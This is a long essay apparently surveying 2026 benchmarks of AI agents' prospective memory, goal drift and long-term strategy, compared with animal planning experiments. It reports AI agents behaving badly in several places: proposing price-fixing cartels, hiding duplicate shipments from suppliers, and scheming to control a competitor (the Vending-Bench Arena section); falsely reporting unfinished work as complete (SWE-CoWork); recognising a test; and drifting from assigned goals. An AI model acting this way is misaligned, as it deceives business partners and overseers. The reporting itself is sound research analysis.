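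In another experiment, the models had to solve a competition mathematics problem and also give a reminder. They gave fewer reminders the longer they reasoned about the problem. Among attempts of equal length, they gave more reminders when they solved the problem than when they failed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that prospective memory depends on spare reasoning capacity, so some missed reminders may have happened because the other task was hard.

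Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, adapted a psychological test called Virtual Week, in which people play through seven imaginary days and have to remember errands. The agent goes through 80 moments in the week. At each one it chooses an everyday activity, such as pouring coffee, and decides whether any of its errands is due. It can also check a clock, email and other sources of information. The score is

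*F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)*

where *TP* is the number of errands done at the right time, *FP* the number of actions taken when they were not due, and *FN* the number of errands missed. An agent that did half of its errands on time and nothing else would score 67%.

GPT-5.4's best score was 79.1%, and the average for eight models in the best setup was 65.1%. Even in the setup that worked best for each kind of errand, the models completed on average just 50% of those that had to wait for a later day and 47% of those whose details changed. This suggests that they have trouble keeping track of delayed errands and updating changed ones. But the averages include some small models, and only seven errands in the week carried over to another day.

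Agents did worst on errands with a hidden cue, such as an appointment that becomes available on a website the agent has to check. No setup got more than 17% of these right. The agent may remember the errand and still not check for the cue, just as someone playing the strategy game Civilization may not check how close a rival is to winning.

Prompting the agents to check every 30 simulated minutes did not solve the problem. Across the eight models, mistimed actions rose from 199 to 489 and the average score fell from 60.0% to 57.8%. The agents had trouble deciding what to do with what they found, and frequent reminders can't fix that. (A stored list of intentions does help small models on this test, according to *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (2026).)

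### Managing a workday

A simple way to test whether agents can keep track of unfinished tasks is to give them more tasks. Microsoft researchers did this with three independently built agents that operate a computer. *CORPGEN* reports that the agents completed 16.7% of their tasks at a quarter of the full load and 8.7% at the full load, which Microsoft's *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work* gives as up to 46 tasks in a six-hour session.

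The agents finished more tasks under the heavier load, about four out of 46 compared with about two out of 12, so the lower percentage could reflect a shortage of time rather than overload. They also failed five tasks out of six at the lighter load, which suggests that many of the individual tasks were too hard for them.

A newer test, Wong's *ORGWorld* (2026), gives agents an entire nine-hour day at a simulated company. Each of the 56 companies has nine business systems and 15 simulated colleagues, and the company handbook consists of 29 documents, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). While new events keep arriving, the agent handles routine work and runs a project that depends on other departments, so it has to leave the project while it waits for a colleague and return to it later.

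Claude Fable 5.2 completed 39 of the 56 days (69.6%). Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4%, and 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. To pass a day, an agent must meet every responsibility and break no rules. An agent could therefore fail a day because it failed at any of the four acts, or because it broke one rule in the handbook while keeping perfect track of its work. The overall scores don't distinguish these cases.

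*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) gives agents a programming assignment and has them find out its requirements from 26 simulated colleagues. Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right person but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. Agents failed to follow up on questions left for later. They also declared work finished too early, since 31% of the requirements they reported as complete failed their tests.

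This looks like a clear failure of agenda monitoring, but it does not explain most of the unfinished assignments. The two leading models completed fewer than 8% of assignments. Xuan also gave GPT-6 Astra and another model all the requirements at the start, so they did not have to chase anyone for them. They passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests but completed no more assignments, because they still could not finish the programming.

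### The school pickup

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 everyday tasks based on real requests to AI assistants. The agent works in a folder that typically contains nearly 200 files, some out of date. The researchers combined 12 models with five harnesses and ran 53,100 attempts.

One task requires the agent's plan to make sure that somebody collects a child from school. Of 531 attempts, 422 (79.5%) failed this requirement. These failures don't necessarily show that the agents lost track of the pickup while arranging other commitments. A plan that leaves time for the pickup still fails if the answer doesn't mention it. The agents also had little time to forget anything, since the median time on the benchmark was under three minutes in every harness. They may have overlooked a constraint in the files, which is closer to a reading error than to losing track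 of an agenda.

Another language model judged the answers and was sometimes too strict. People who checked a sample of its verdicts on safety requirements, which include the pickup, confirmed 81 of 84 passes but only 10 of 17 failures. If the same error rates applied to the pickup task, the true failure rate would be a little under half, which is still high for something as important as collecting a child.

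The benchmark's overall scores also need careful interpretation. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall pass rate, 62.5%. One task asks for a restaurant that suits a group of friends and for the files that support the choice. The agents picked the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts but passed only 152 of those attempts, mostly because they did not name all the supporting files. A user who only wanted a restaurant recommendation would probably have rated the agents higher.

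### Comparing agents with professionals

None of these results shows how well a person would do. For *CoworkerBench*, Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026) recruited 54 professionals to work through the same simulated days as the agents. The benchmark has 100 workdays in 60 occupations. The agent takes over a job with promises already made and requests waiting in the inbox, and it has to work out what to do without being assigned a task.

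Each turn takes 30 simulated seconds regardless of how fast the model runs, so slow hardware can't cause a missed deadline. An agent that misses one has done things in the wrong order or misjudged them. Other language models play the agent's colleagues, who can refuse requests or put pressure on it.

In one workday, the agent schedules programmes for a television station. A network broadcast displaces a local show, and an advertiser needs a new slot. Under the advertiser's contract, which is in the agent's files, the agent may offer one only after the sales manager agrees in writing. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best agent tested, waited for approval in one of its three attempts and made the offer too early in the other two. In those two, it kept track of the open item but misjudged when to act on it. It may also have missed the rule, which would again be a reading error.

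On average, agents passed 92.8% of the checks on technical work and 69.7% of those that depended on other people. Yet the average agent did better than the professionals on everything except discretion and fairness, where it did no better than they did. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents because the researchers kept only workdays that at least one of four AI models had failed during development. It also disadvantages the professionals, who were new to the simulated company and its software and may manage a workday better in their own offices.

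An agent's mistakes on such a day don't prove that it can't monitor an agenda, because by the same reasoning the professionals' results would prove that they can't either.

### Goal drift

Goal drift, in which an agent gradually stops pursuing the goal it started with, is a slower failure than missing a deadline. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund and told them either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. The models then received news stories and emails that contained arguments for the opposite goal but no instruction to switch.

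All four models drifted from their goal to some extent. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Stating the goal more forcefully reduced drift in every model.

Some runs also tested whether an agent could return to its main goal after a detour. For example, the agent had to make money until the fund reached a certain size, which it had to check itself, and then go back to reducing emissions. The longer the detour, the more the agents drifted from the main goal afterwards. Some kept buying the wrong shares, and some failed to sell those they had bought during the detour. Arike and colleagues attribute much of this to pattern-matching, in which a model continues the behaviour already in its context. If they are right, much of the drift may not have come from forgetting the goal.

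Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. They measured drift at each step as

*drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M) / T*

where *A* is the money in shares that fit the goal, *M* is the money in shares that don't, and *T* is the total budget. The score is 0 when all the money is in the right shares and 1 when it is all in the wrong ones. Apart from GPT-4o-mini, which they included for comparison, every model stayed at or near 0 for 30 steps under pressure.

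The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the stock-trading tests. After a long detour, most models identified the right goal and put new money into the right shares, but kept old shares that they should have sold. This resembles goal neglect, because the models identified the goal but carried out only part of it. In other runs, unclear instructions explain some of the drift. GPT-5-mini, for instance, recovered fully only when the prompt stated that the goal also covered shares the fund already held. The prompt for the detour runs did state this, so the same explanation doesn't apply to them.

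Obedience does not explain the differences between models well. When a user directly contradicted the original goal, Qwen3-235B kept to that goal more often than any model outside the GPT-5 family, but it was among the models most prone to drift after a takeover.

### Degree or kind

All-or-nothing scoring magnifies small differences between models on ORGWorld, just as it does on tasks with many steps, so the wide gap between their scores may not mean that a few have an ability the rest lack. If each workday contained 20 independent responsibilities, an agent that got 98.2% of them right would complete about 70% of the days, while one that got 92.3% right would complete about 20%.

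Even a sharp divide between the models would not support the argument's third premise, which concerns a difference in kind between animals and present AI systems. Claude Fable 5.2 and the systems that did badly are all language models, so if it has the ability and they don't, language models can have it.

Other results also point to a difference of degree. On PM-Bench, three Qwen3 models of increasing size scored 42.0%, 43.1% and 51.4% in the basic setup. Newer models resist the kind of pressure that made all four models tested by Arike and colleagues drift. On CoworkerBench, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded at least once in three attempts on 84.0% of the workdays, but all three times on only 50.0%. So on about a third of the workdays, the agent was able to succeed but did not do so reliably.

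Reliability is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to hand a job to an agent, because the agent can't redo a real workday. The tests with many open commitments are also short, covering at most a simulated week. The goal-drift runs cover years of simulated trading, but in a few dozen steps and with only one goal at a time. Neither kind of test provides much evidence about whether an agent could keep track of a full agenda for months.

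Failing to hold back is one weakness on CoworkerBench that seems less likely to disappear as models improve. More reasoning reduced agents' failures to act by 30%, but their failures to hold back by only 10%. A general index of AI capability correlated strongly with performance on most of the checks (0.87), but only weakly with keeping a secret (0.30). Waiting for a sales manager's approval is part of monitoring an agenda, because an open item depends on that approval. Keeping a secret mostly requires judgment about other people, and an agent could be bad at it while keeping perfect track of its own commitments.

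## Long-term strategy

An agent can keep perfect track of its agenda and still work on the wrong things. The mover could complete every item on the list for 20 June and end up in a flat so expensive that nothing is left to save each month. Whether that matters depends on a ten-year policy, which can't be worked out from a to-do list for June.

### How a strategy differs from a long plan

A plan fixes its steps in advance, whereas a strategy is a rule that gives an action *a* for each situation *s* that may arise. Game theorists write it as

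*a = π(s)*

Suppose the mover plans to buy a certain kind of house in 2036 with a deposit of £40,000. If house prices rise by a fifth, the plan fails. A longer plan would not help, because nobody can list steps for events they haven't foreseen. A strategy of spending at most a quarter of income on rent and saving the difference still applies after the price rise, and also after a pay rise, a redundancy or the offer of a larger flat.

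For game theorists, "always take the nearest flat" is a strategy too. A long-term strategy also has to trade present gains against later ones. Economists often describe that trade with a discount factor *γ*, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its value a gain keeps for each year of waiting:

*V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …*

Here *r₀* is this year's gain, *r₁* is next year's, and so on. Someone with a *γ* of 0.95 values £1,000 in ten years at about £600 today, and may well choose the cheap flat. Someone with a *γ* of 0.5 values it at about £1 and has no reason to save for a house.

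Following a good strategy is hard partly because the results arrive late. Someone who moves to a smaller flat to save money may find out only in year ten whether the savings were enough, and for the first few years will mainly notice having less space. Other people also react to the same conditions, so if many savers want small homes, they bid up the prices. A good test of long-term strategy therefore needs surprises, rivals and delayed results, and few tests have all three.

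### Apes, jays and ravens

Experiments on animals have mostly tested one component of strategy: acting now for a benefit that comes only later. Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call tested this in *Apes save tools for future use* (2006). They trained five bonobos and five orangutans to get a fruit treat out of an apparatus with a tool, according to Scientific American. Then they blocked the apparatus and gave each ape five minutes with suitable and unsuitable tools. The ape went to a waiting room, and the experimenters removed any tools it had left behind. An hour later it could return to the apparatus, but it could get the fruit only if it had taken a suitable tool and brought it back.

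The apes did this more often than a baseline rate would predict. A second experiment extended the delay to 14 hours, and a third showed that the apes could succeed without seeing the apparatus when they chose a tool. Call said in Science Update's *Ape Planning* (2006) that the results did not show "the same depth and the same sophistication" as human thinking about the future. The apes presumably also wanted fruit when they picked up the tool, so present appetite may have driven the choice.

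An experiment with western scrub-jays by Caroline Raby and colleagues (2007) controls better for habit. The jays spent alternate mornings in two compartments and got breakfast in only one of them. In the evenings they ate powdered pine nuts, which they could not store. One evening, the researchers gave them whole nuts, which they could store in either compartment. The jays stored about three times as many in the compartment where they had gone without breakfast. In a second experiment, the jays got a different breakfast food in each compartment, and they stored each food mainly in the compartment that usually lacked it.

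The jays had only one evening to store food in each experiment, so they could not have learned from the results of storing it in the right place. But a tendency to spread each food evenly between places would produce the same pattern. In another study that year, jays came to store the food they would want when they retrieved it, even if they had just eaten their fill of it. This is evidence against the idea that they store whatever they want to eat at the time.

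Storing food is natural for a jay, so an inherited tendency may partly explain why jays do it. In 2017, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath therefore tested five ravens on two things that ravens don't do in the wild. The birds learned to open a box of food with a stone tool and to exchange a token for food with a person. Later they had to choose the tool or the token from a tray of objects before they could use it. They chose correctly nearly 80% of the time when they had to wait 15 minutes, and close to 90% of the time when they had to wait 17 hours. They also often passed up a small piece of food to take the tool or token instead.

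### Could learned values explain the choices?

Training may have made the tool attractive in itself, in which case the animals did not need to think about the future at all. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, tested this idea by simulating the ape and raven experiments with a model that only learns associations. In the model, each object or situation has a learned value *w*, which changes after every experience:

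*new w = w + α(u + w′ − w)*

Here *u* is the built-in value of whatever comes next, such as food, *w′* is its learned value, and *α* is the speed of learning. Suppose food is worth 1, the tool leads straight to food, and *α* is 0.1. After 20 successful uses, the tool has a value of *1 − 0.9²⁰*, or about 0.88, while an object that never led to food still has a value of 0. Anything that regularly leads to the tool also gains some value. An animal that takes the most valuable object on the tray will take the tool, even if it has no representation of the box or of tomorrow.

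Lind concluded that associative learning could explain the results of both experiments. In an earlier study, chimpanzees and orangutans kept an object and later traded it for food. *Great apes can defer exchange*, the paper reporting that study, similarly acknowledges that the apes may have picked the object because training had rewarded it so heavily.

In a 2018 reply to other critics, Osvath and Kabadayi maintained that ravens do plan flexibly. One argument for this is that the ravens took into account how long they would have to wait, whereas a value attached to the tool alone would be the same whatever the delay. The model could perhaps reproduce this if it also learned values for the surroundings. The crows that chose different objects depending on which apparatus they had just seen are harder to explain, because no single object was always the best choice.

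In *Apes produce tools for future use*, chimpanzees, orangutans and bonobos had time to prepare tools before they got access to food that required eight tools, one tool or none. They made tools mainly when they would need them, whereas apes that just liked tools would have made them in every condition. The jays also fit Lind's explanation less easily, because they stored food in a place they associated with hunger, and the place's low learned value should have discouraged them from storing food there.

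Even if Lind is right, the animals' behaviour was still useful. He points out that associative learning models can beat people at chess, so an ability based on associations need not be weak. In all these experiments, however, the animal prepared for one event within a day, had no rival, and soon found out whether it had chosen well. The results support the claim that some animals prepare for the next day, but not that they have a strategy for the coming year.

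### A simulated year with a vending machine

Simulations let researchers test AI systems over much longer periods. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) put agents in charge of a simulated vending machine, where each job, such as ordering stock or setting a price, was simple. The better models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in irrelevant "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered. The failures were not clearly connected to when the context window filled up, so a lack of memory does not seem to have caused them.

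*Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version that Petersson's company, Andon Labs, now runs. The agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year. It looks for suppliers online, haggles with them by email, stocks the machine and pays a fee of $2 a day. The $500 would cover the fee for 250 days without any sales, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers try to cheat, reliable ones may go out of business, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds.

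The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, usually averaged over five runs. Unsold stock doesn't count, so a good agent has to invest early in the year and run down its stock towards the end. The table shows some of the highest scores in order of release. The last column compares them with $63,000, which Epoch AI reports as Andon Labs' estimate of what a strong human strategy could earn.

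| Model | Average final balance | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 26% |

In September 2026 Andon Labs estimated that the best score was rising by about $822 a month. At that pace, agents would need nearly five more years to reach $63,000. The $63,000 is a calculation of what good play would earn, not an average from real people who ran the machine for a year, so it doesn't show how far agents are behind a typical shopkeeper.

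The reason for low scores has probably changed since 2025. Andon Labs reports that the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year, show no sign of getting worse, and find good prices by bargaining or changing supplier. If they fall short of $63,000, the quality of their business decisions is a more likely cause than a breakdown partway through the year.

Claude Fable 5.2 completed more workdays than any other model on ORGWorld, but it came 12th here with $9,628, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item on Andon Labs' results. It placed only small orders, which ruled out wholesale prices, and it bargained so weakly that it paid 40% more for the same goods. It also recognised the test and remembered details of the original paper. When a supplier went bankrupt, it suspected a trap. An agent that thinks its customers are fake may run the business differently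 from a real one. Andon Labs considers reluctance to take risks only part of the explanation. The agent also had trouble with its memory.

### Rivals at the same location

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade and undercut each other's prices, but each gets its own score. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. Andon Labs published newer results in September 2026 in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*.

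| Model | Alone | Against the other two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |

All three earned less in competition, but they had to share the customers, so they would have earned less even with equally good strategies. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games.

The agents' writing during these games is better evidence of strategy than their balances. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price-fixing cartel in all six of its games. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it as a wholesale customer so that it could later dictate the competitor's prices. Grok 4.7 recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers. An agent without any long-term strategy would have no use for these tactics, although they are dishonest and some would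 be illegal in a real business.

Andon Labs has also tested models with real money in *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where three models each started five online businesses and all 15 lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000 and that GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89. Astra spent little on advertising and made no sales. Claude Fable 5.2's businesses made 11 sales between them but lost an average of $203. Many sound businesses lose money in their first three days, and a test this short rewards an agent for spending nothing, so it is a poor measure of long-term strategy.

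### A startup with clients it cannot trust

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) simulates a startup in which the consequences of decisions take longer to appear than they do when an agent runs a vending machine, where a bad price lowers sales the next day. The agent begins with $200,000, eight employees and six possible clients. For a year it chooses contracts, assigns staff to them and pays salaries that rise with every completed job.

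Finishing a client's jobs builds trust, and jobs for a client with full trust take only half as much work. But each job also slightly reduces the trust of all the other clients, so an agent does best if it picks one or two clients early and stays with them. About a third of the clients are bad. They pay well, but once the agent has accepted a job, they increase the work so much that the agent can hardly meet the deadline. The agent is told that some clients are unreliable but not which ones, so it has to work that out from its own failures. It sees only its last 20 turns and its own notes.

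He and colleagues ran 12 models three times each in early 2026. Only Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 consistently finished with more than their starting capital, and each averaged over $1 million. Two other models made a profit on average, and seven finished below $200,000. Developers have since released several newer generations of models, so these results are weak evidence about the best agents of late 2026. They are still useful because He and colleagues compared four agents' notes with their actions.

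| Model | Average final funds | Notes | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1.27 million | Rules, a list of bad clients and success rates, revised about 34 times | Mostly followed the notes, but in one run took a job from a client on the list |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $394,000 | About two entries per run | Repeated the same four commands every turn |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $103,000 | A correct formula for checking deadlines, and a rule to do one job at a time | Accepted four jobs on the next turn without checking them |
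| Grok 4.20 | $14,000 | Accurate warnings about money and bad clients | Took a job from a client it had never succeeded with, six days before its money ran out |

An agent can fail at strategy by having none, by following a poor one or by abandoning a good one. Gemini 3 Flash comes closest to having none. Agents that divided their work among many clients followed a poor strategy, because they never built enough trust to reduce the work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.20 abandoned good strategies, or at least never acted on them.

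The agent with no visible strategy earned nearly four times as much as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had written down the right rules. A rough calculation helps to explain this. About 32% of the jobs on offer come from bad clients, and a failed job costs 35% of its advertised reward *R*. An agent that accepts jobs blindly, completes all the honest ones and fails the rest earns an average of

*0.68R − 0.32 × 0.35R ≈ 0.57R*

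per job. That may be enough to cover salaries, provided the agent has the staff to finish the honest jobs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often didn't, because it had an average of seven jobs open at once. A simple routine carried out consistently can therefore beat a good strategy that exists only on paper, and a final balance alone can't reveal which of the two an agent had.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 may have given up its own strategy to follow its instructions. The instructions for every agent recommended running several jobs at the same time when possible, which contradicted the rule Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written for itself. But the instructions don't justify accepting jobs without checking whether the staff could finish them.

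Across YC-Bench, the most important issue was avoiding bad clients, and the most common problem was having no policy for doing so. Two-thirds of the runs produced no list of clients to avoid, and half the models took jobs from bad clients more often than random choice would have. Claude Opus 4.6 had typically identified bad clients by about turn 25, so the available information was enough to identify them.

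### Twenty seasons of football

*FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) extended the period to 20 years. Fifteen models each ran a simulated football club, where they bought and sold players, negotiated contracts and invested in facilities and young talent. A board could fire them for bad results or bad finances. Nobody, including a player's own club, knew the player's true ability, and sellers raised their secret price after rejecting a bid. Each model made decisions at about 340 to 400 points during the run, each in a new conversation. It could look up past facts, but it kept its reasons and intentions only if it wrote them in a notebook.

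| Player | Score |
|---|---|
| Program that can read the hidden information | 95.54 |
| Claude Fable 5 (best model) | 90.94 |
| Best of six people | 74.64 |
| Second-best person | 59.95 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (worst model) | 36.90 |
| Program with sensible fixed rules | 17.05 |

The six people had never played before. The board fired four of them for good between the eighth and thirteenth seasons, and none of these four scored above 6. Experienced players would surely do better, so the comparison shows only that most of the models manage a club better than a beginner does.

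The score adds up trophies, growth in the club's value and the value of its squad. Trophies contribute *18 ln(1 + H/60)* points, where *H* rises by 100 for each league title, so the first title adds almost 18 points and the eleventh fewer than 2. A manager who wins every year by spending all the club's money therefore scores badly, and the best approach changes over time.

Early results were a poor guide to the final ones. In one of the three simulated worlds, the ranking after five years had a correlation of only 0.19 with the ranking after 20. DeepSeek V4 Pro led after both five and ten years but finished 12th. This is a good reason to be suspicious of short tests of strategy.

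The strongest models adjusted as the end approached. A new training ground takes several years to pay for itself, so buying one in year 19 wastes money. Claude Fable 5 cut such investments from 2.4 per season to 0.8 in the last four years, whereas Gemini 3.5 Flash increased them from 2.4 to 3.3. Across the 15 models, those that cut back more tended to score higher (a correlation of −0.58 between the change in investment and the score). However, Wang and colleagues examined six kinds of behaviour in only 15 models, so some of the patterns they found may be due to chance.

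All the models also competed in a single league, where every signing took a player away from a rival. Claude Fable 5 ranked first again, with a lower score of 76.26, but Kimi K2.6 fell from second to ninth and GPT-5.6 Terra from third to tenth. Ten different models won the title at least once, whereas the best clubs had stayed on top for years against fixed opponents. A strategy that works against fixed opponents may fail against rivals who bid for the same players, but this league ran only once, so luck could explain part of the reshuffle.

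The clearest example of a lasting strategy comes from the league's notebooks, where Claude Fable 5 kept one plan for all 20 years and revised it without starting again. Gemini 3 Flash dealt with one crisis at a time. It made 452 transfer offers, compared with Claude Fable 5's 91, and led the table in year 5 but finished 13th. Claude Opus 4.8 had a good strategy but never carried it out. It wrote in year 10 that it should spend idle cash on better players and in year 19 that it should spend it on younger ones, but it ended with about 2,100 million unspent.

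Wang and colleagues also count it as a failure when an agent keeps adding to its notebook without removing anything, because the current situation gets lost among old entries. GPT-5.6 Sol kept that kind of notebook and still came fourth out of 15 when it played alone, so messy notes seem to do less harm than good notes that the agent ignores.

### Learning from results that come late

A strategy improves only if the agent learns from the results, and the football agents were bad at learning about prices. Half the models needed 30 or more offers for each player they signed, and even Claude Fable 5 needed nine. The program that could read the sellers' secret prices always succeeded with its first offer, which is an unfair standard. But none of the agents learned roughly how much more to bid over 20 years, though they could have done so after hundreds of rejections.

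In July 2026, EBR-bench looked for learning across repeated plays and found no improvement. Scores may stay flat because an agent draws no lessons from its earlier attempts, draws the wrong ones, or writes down the right ones and then ignores them, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. The same agents can learn within a single run. Claude Opus 4.6 spent its first ten turns in YC-Bench finding out how the simulation worked, then changed its own rules in response. So the difficulty may be in carrying lessons over to a new attempt, which depends on what the agents have stored.

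### The rival that nobody checked on

An agent can also follow its own strategy faithfully and lose because it isn't watching its rivals' strategies. *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026) describes games of Civilization VI run to find out whether an agent can hold a goal across hundreds of decisions. In this strategy game, players lead rival nations and can win in six ways.

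In one game, the agent had a dominant trade network and alliances on every border, and it was close to winning by diplomacy. But French culture had been spreading into every city on the map for about a hundred turns, and by the time the agent noticed, it could find no peaceful way to stop France from winning by culture. On turn 305 it attacked Toulouse with nuclear weapons to prevent the culture victory, but France won by a different route.

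This agent had a long-term strategy and followed it well for most of the game, but the strategy lacked a regular check on how close rivals were to winning. The author partly blames the interface. A human player sees the map and gets notifications, whereas the agent sees only the information it requests, and the standard summary is four lines about its own nation. In another game the author describes, France spread its religion for 76 turns while the agent built up its science. The agent had tools for tracking religion and standing instructions to use them, so the interface can't be the whole explanation. The same weakness appeared on PM-Bench, where agents did worst on errands whose cue they had to look for.

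### Holding animals to the same standard

Tests of long-term strategy are far more demanding for machines than for animals. An ape passes if it carries a tool out of a room and brings it back the next morning. An AI agent with a notes file could pass the equivalent test by writing down what it needs and when, but nobody would take that as proof of long-term strategy. If the standard is a policy that lasts through surprises, competition and months without clear results, none of the experiments with apes, jays or ravens tests for anything close to it. The argument's first premise, as it applies to long-term strategy, therefore rests mostly on observations of animals in the wild.

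Every autumn, squirrels bury nuts, giving up food now to have food in winter. But young squirrels do this before they have ever lived through a winter, so they are following a policy that evolution supplied. If that counts as a long-term strategy, so should one that an AI model acquired in training, such as the habit of saving money for later or keeping a good supplier. Requiring the agent to invent the strategy itself would exclude the squirrel, but there would be a better case for including Claude Opus 4.6, which began its simulated year without knowing which clients were bad and wrote its own rules for dealing with them.

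## Whose agenda it is: the model's, the software's or the user's

Claude Opus 4.6 kept its rules about bad clients in a notes file that the harness stored, and it was running a startup only because He and colleagues had told it to. A sceptic might therefore say that the agenda belonged to the software or to the people who set the task, unlike the agenda of a mouse, which has no harness and takes no instructions.

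### What happens to a note

Suppose an agent is managing the house move, and the removal firm writes on Thursday that the van may have to come on Monday instead of Saturday.

1. The harness sends the model the email, its instructions and its current notes.
2. The model asks to add a line: "If the firm confirms Monday, change the parking permit."
3. The harness saves the line. Later it removes Thursday's messages from the context window to make room.
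4. On Friday the firm confirms. The harness sends this email to the model, again with the notes.
5. The model connects the email with the note and asks to open the council's website.

The harness stored the line and showed it to the model again. The model chose what to write, detected that the condition had been met and picked the next action, so it does most of the monitoring in this loop.

Some harnesses do more. One might search the notes for dates and send a reminder when a date arrives. An ordinary program could even work through a fixed checklist and call the model only to fill in each form, in which case the program would be monitoring the agenda. So the objection that the harness does the monitoring is true of only some agents.

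Chen and colleagues add that people often confuse the length of a task, the size of the model's context window and the memory of the whole system. A model with a small window can get through a long task if the harness summarises as it goes, and a model with a huge window may still start every session with no memory of the last. They report that the harness often limits the length of task an agent can complete, and they list how to divide credit between model and harness as an open problem.

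### Adding a record of unfinished business

One way to study that division is to keep the model and change the harness. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, replaced the usual history of past steps with a structured record of the present:

*B = (W, G, E, A)*

Here *W* is the agent's current picture of the world, *G* is its goal, *E* lists what it still needs to find out, and *A* lists what it still needs to bring about. These two lists are close to an agenda, though only for a single task. At each step the agent picks one open item to work on, acts, and drafts an update to the record. A separate checker then looks for contradictions, such as a microwave recorded as both open and closed, and the agent corrects them.

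The harness also calculates whether the agent is stuck. In simplified form, the score is

*health = 1 − P × max(S, R)*

where *P* is the share of open items that stayed open throughout the last several steps, *S* is the share of those steps that brought no progress, and *R* measures how often the same situation came back. (The harness does this separately for *E* and *A* and uses the lower result.) If three of four items stayed open, eight of ten steps brought no progress and *R* was 0.5, the score would be *1 − 0.75 × 0.8*, or 0.4. When the score falls too low, the harness restricts what the agent may do next, for instance by ruling out an action that has just had no effect.

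This harness achieved the best overall result on all four benchmarks with each of three models. Its largest relative gain over the strongest alternative was 22.68% on simulated household tasks and 37.89% on one set of diagnosis tasks. A relative gain of 22.68% would raise a score of 50% to about 61%. Luo and colleagues removed parts of the system and found that the record, the checks and the recovery rules all contributed.

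This supports the sceptic more than an ordinary notes file does, because here the software helps detect that the agent is making no progress, which is part of monitoring. But comparisons that keep the harness and change the model count against the sceptic. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose steeply in the standard harness as newer models came out. Every agent on YC-Bench had a place for notes, but Gemini 3 Flash hardly used it, while Claude Opus 4.6 revised its notes often. If the notes file itself had provided the monitoring, it should have helped both models.

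### The reply about diaries

People rely on external memory too. In the best-known argument from this fact, *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes useful information in a notebook he always carries. The notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for other people, so Clark and Chalmers concluded that its contents are among his beliefs. By the same reasoning, an agent's notes file is part of the agent.

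The comparison works less well for harnesses that put the notes in front of the model at every step, because Otto has to remember to open his notebook. A mover whose sister reads the list aloud every morning gets more help than one who keeps a diary, and the sister deserves some of the credit if the tax return goes in on time. Agents' trouble with hidden cues on PM-Bench suggests that this kind of help matters.

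People who lose a diary still remember part of what was in it. A model that loses its notes and the relevant part of its context has nothing left from the job and would have to rebuild the list from the inbox. An agent is more fragile than a person in this respect, but that doesn't show that it failed to manage the list while it had it.

Animals manage without written agendas, though their surroundings sometimes remind them what to do. The tokens in Panzee's yard, for example, may have reminded her of the food indoors, as a note would.

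The diary reply therefore succeeds only if the claim is about agents, meaning a model together with its software. LeCun could accept every result in which the software stored the notes and still maintain that a language model by itself has no agenda.

### Agents that keep running

Most benchmarks reset the agent after each task, so it can't carry an unfinished commitment into the next one. Animals are never reset in this way. The philosopher Leonard Dung notes in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that a chatbot unable to carry knowledge between conversations is severely limited in how far ahead it can plan. A memory that lasts between sessions removes that particular limit.

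*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, asked 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The agents worked in parallel on the same code, without active human intervention, for nearly 2,000 sessions, or about 125 per agent. The resulting compiler was 100,000 lines long and could compile the Linux kernel for three types of processor. The agents' work must have carried over from session to session, and the shared code itself probably preserved much of it, since anyone who opens a half-finished program can see some of what is missing. A house move leaves fewer traces of what remains to be done, since a half-packed flat doesn't show that a tax return is due.

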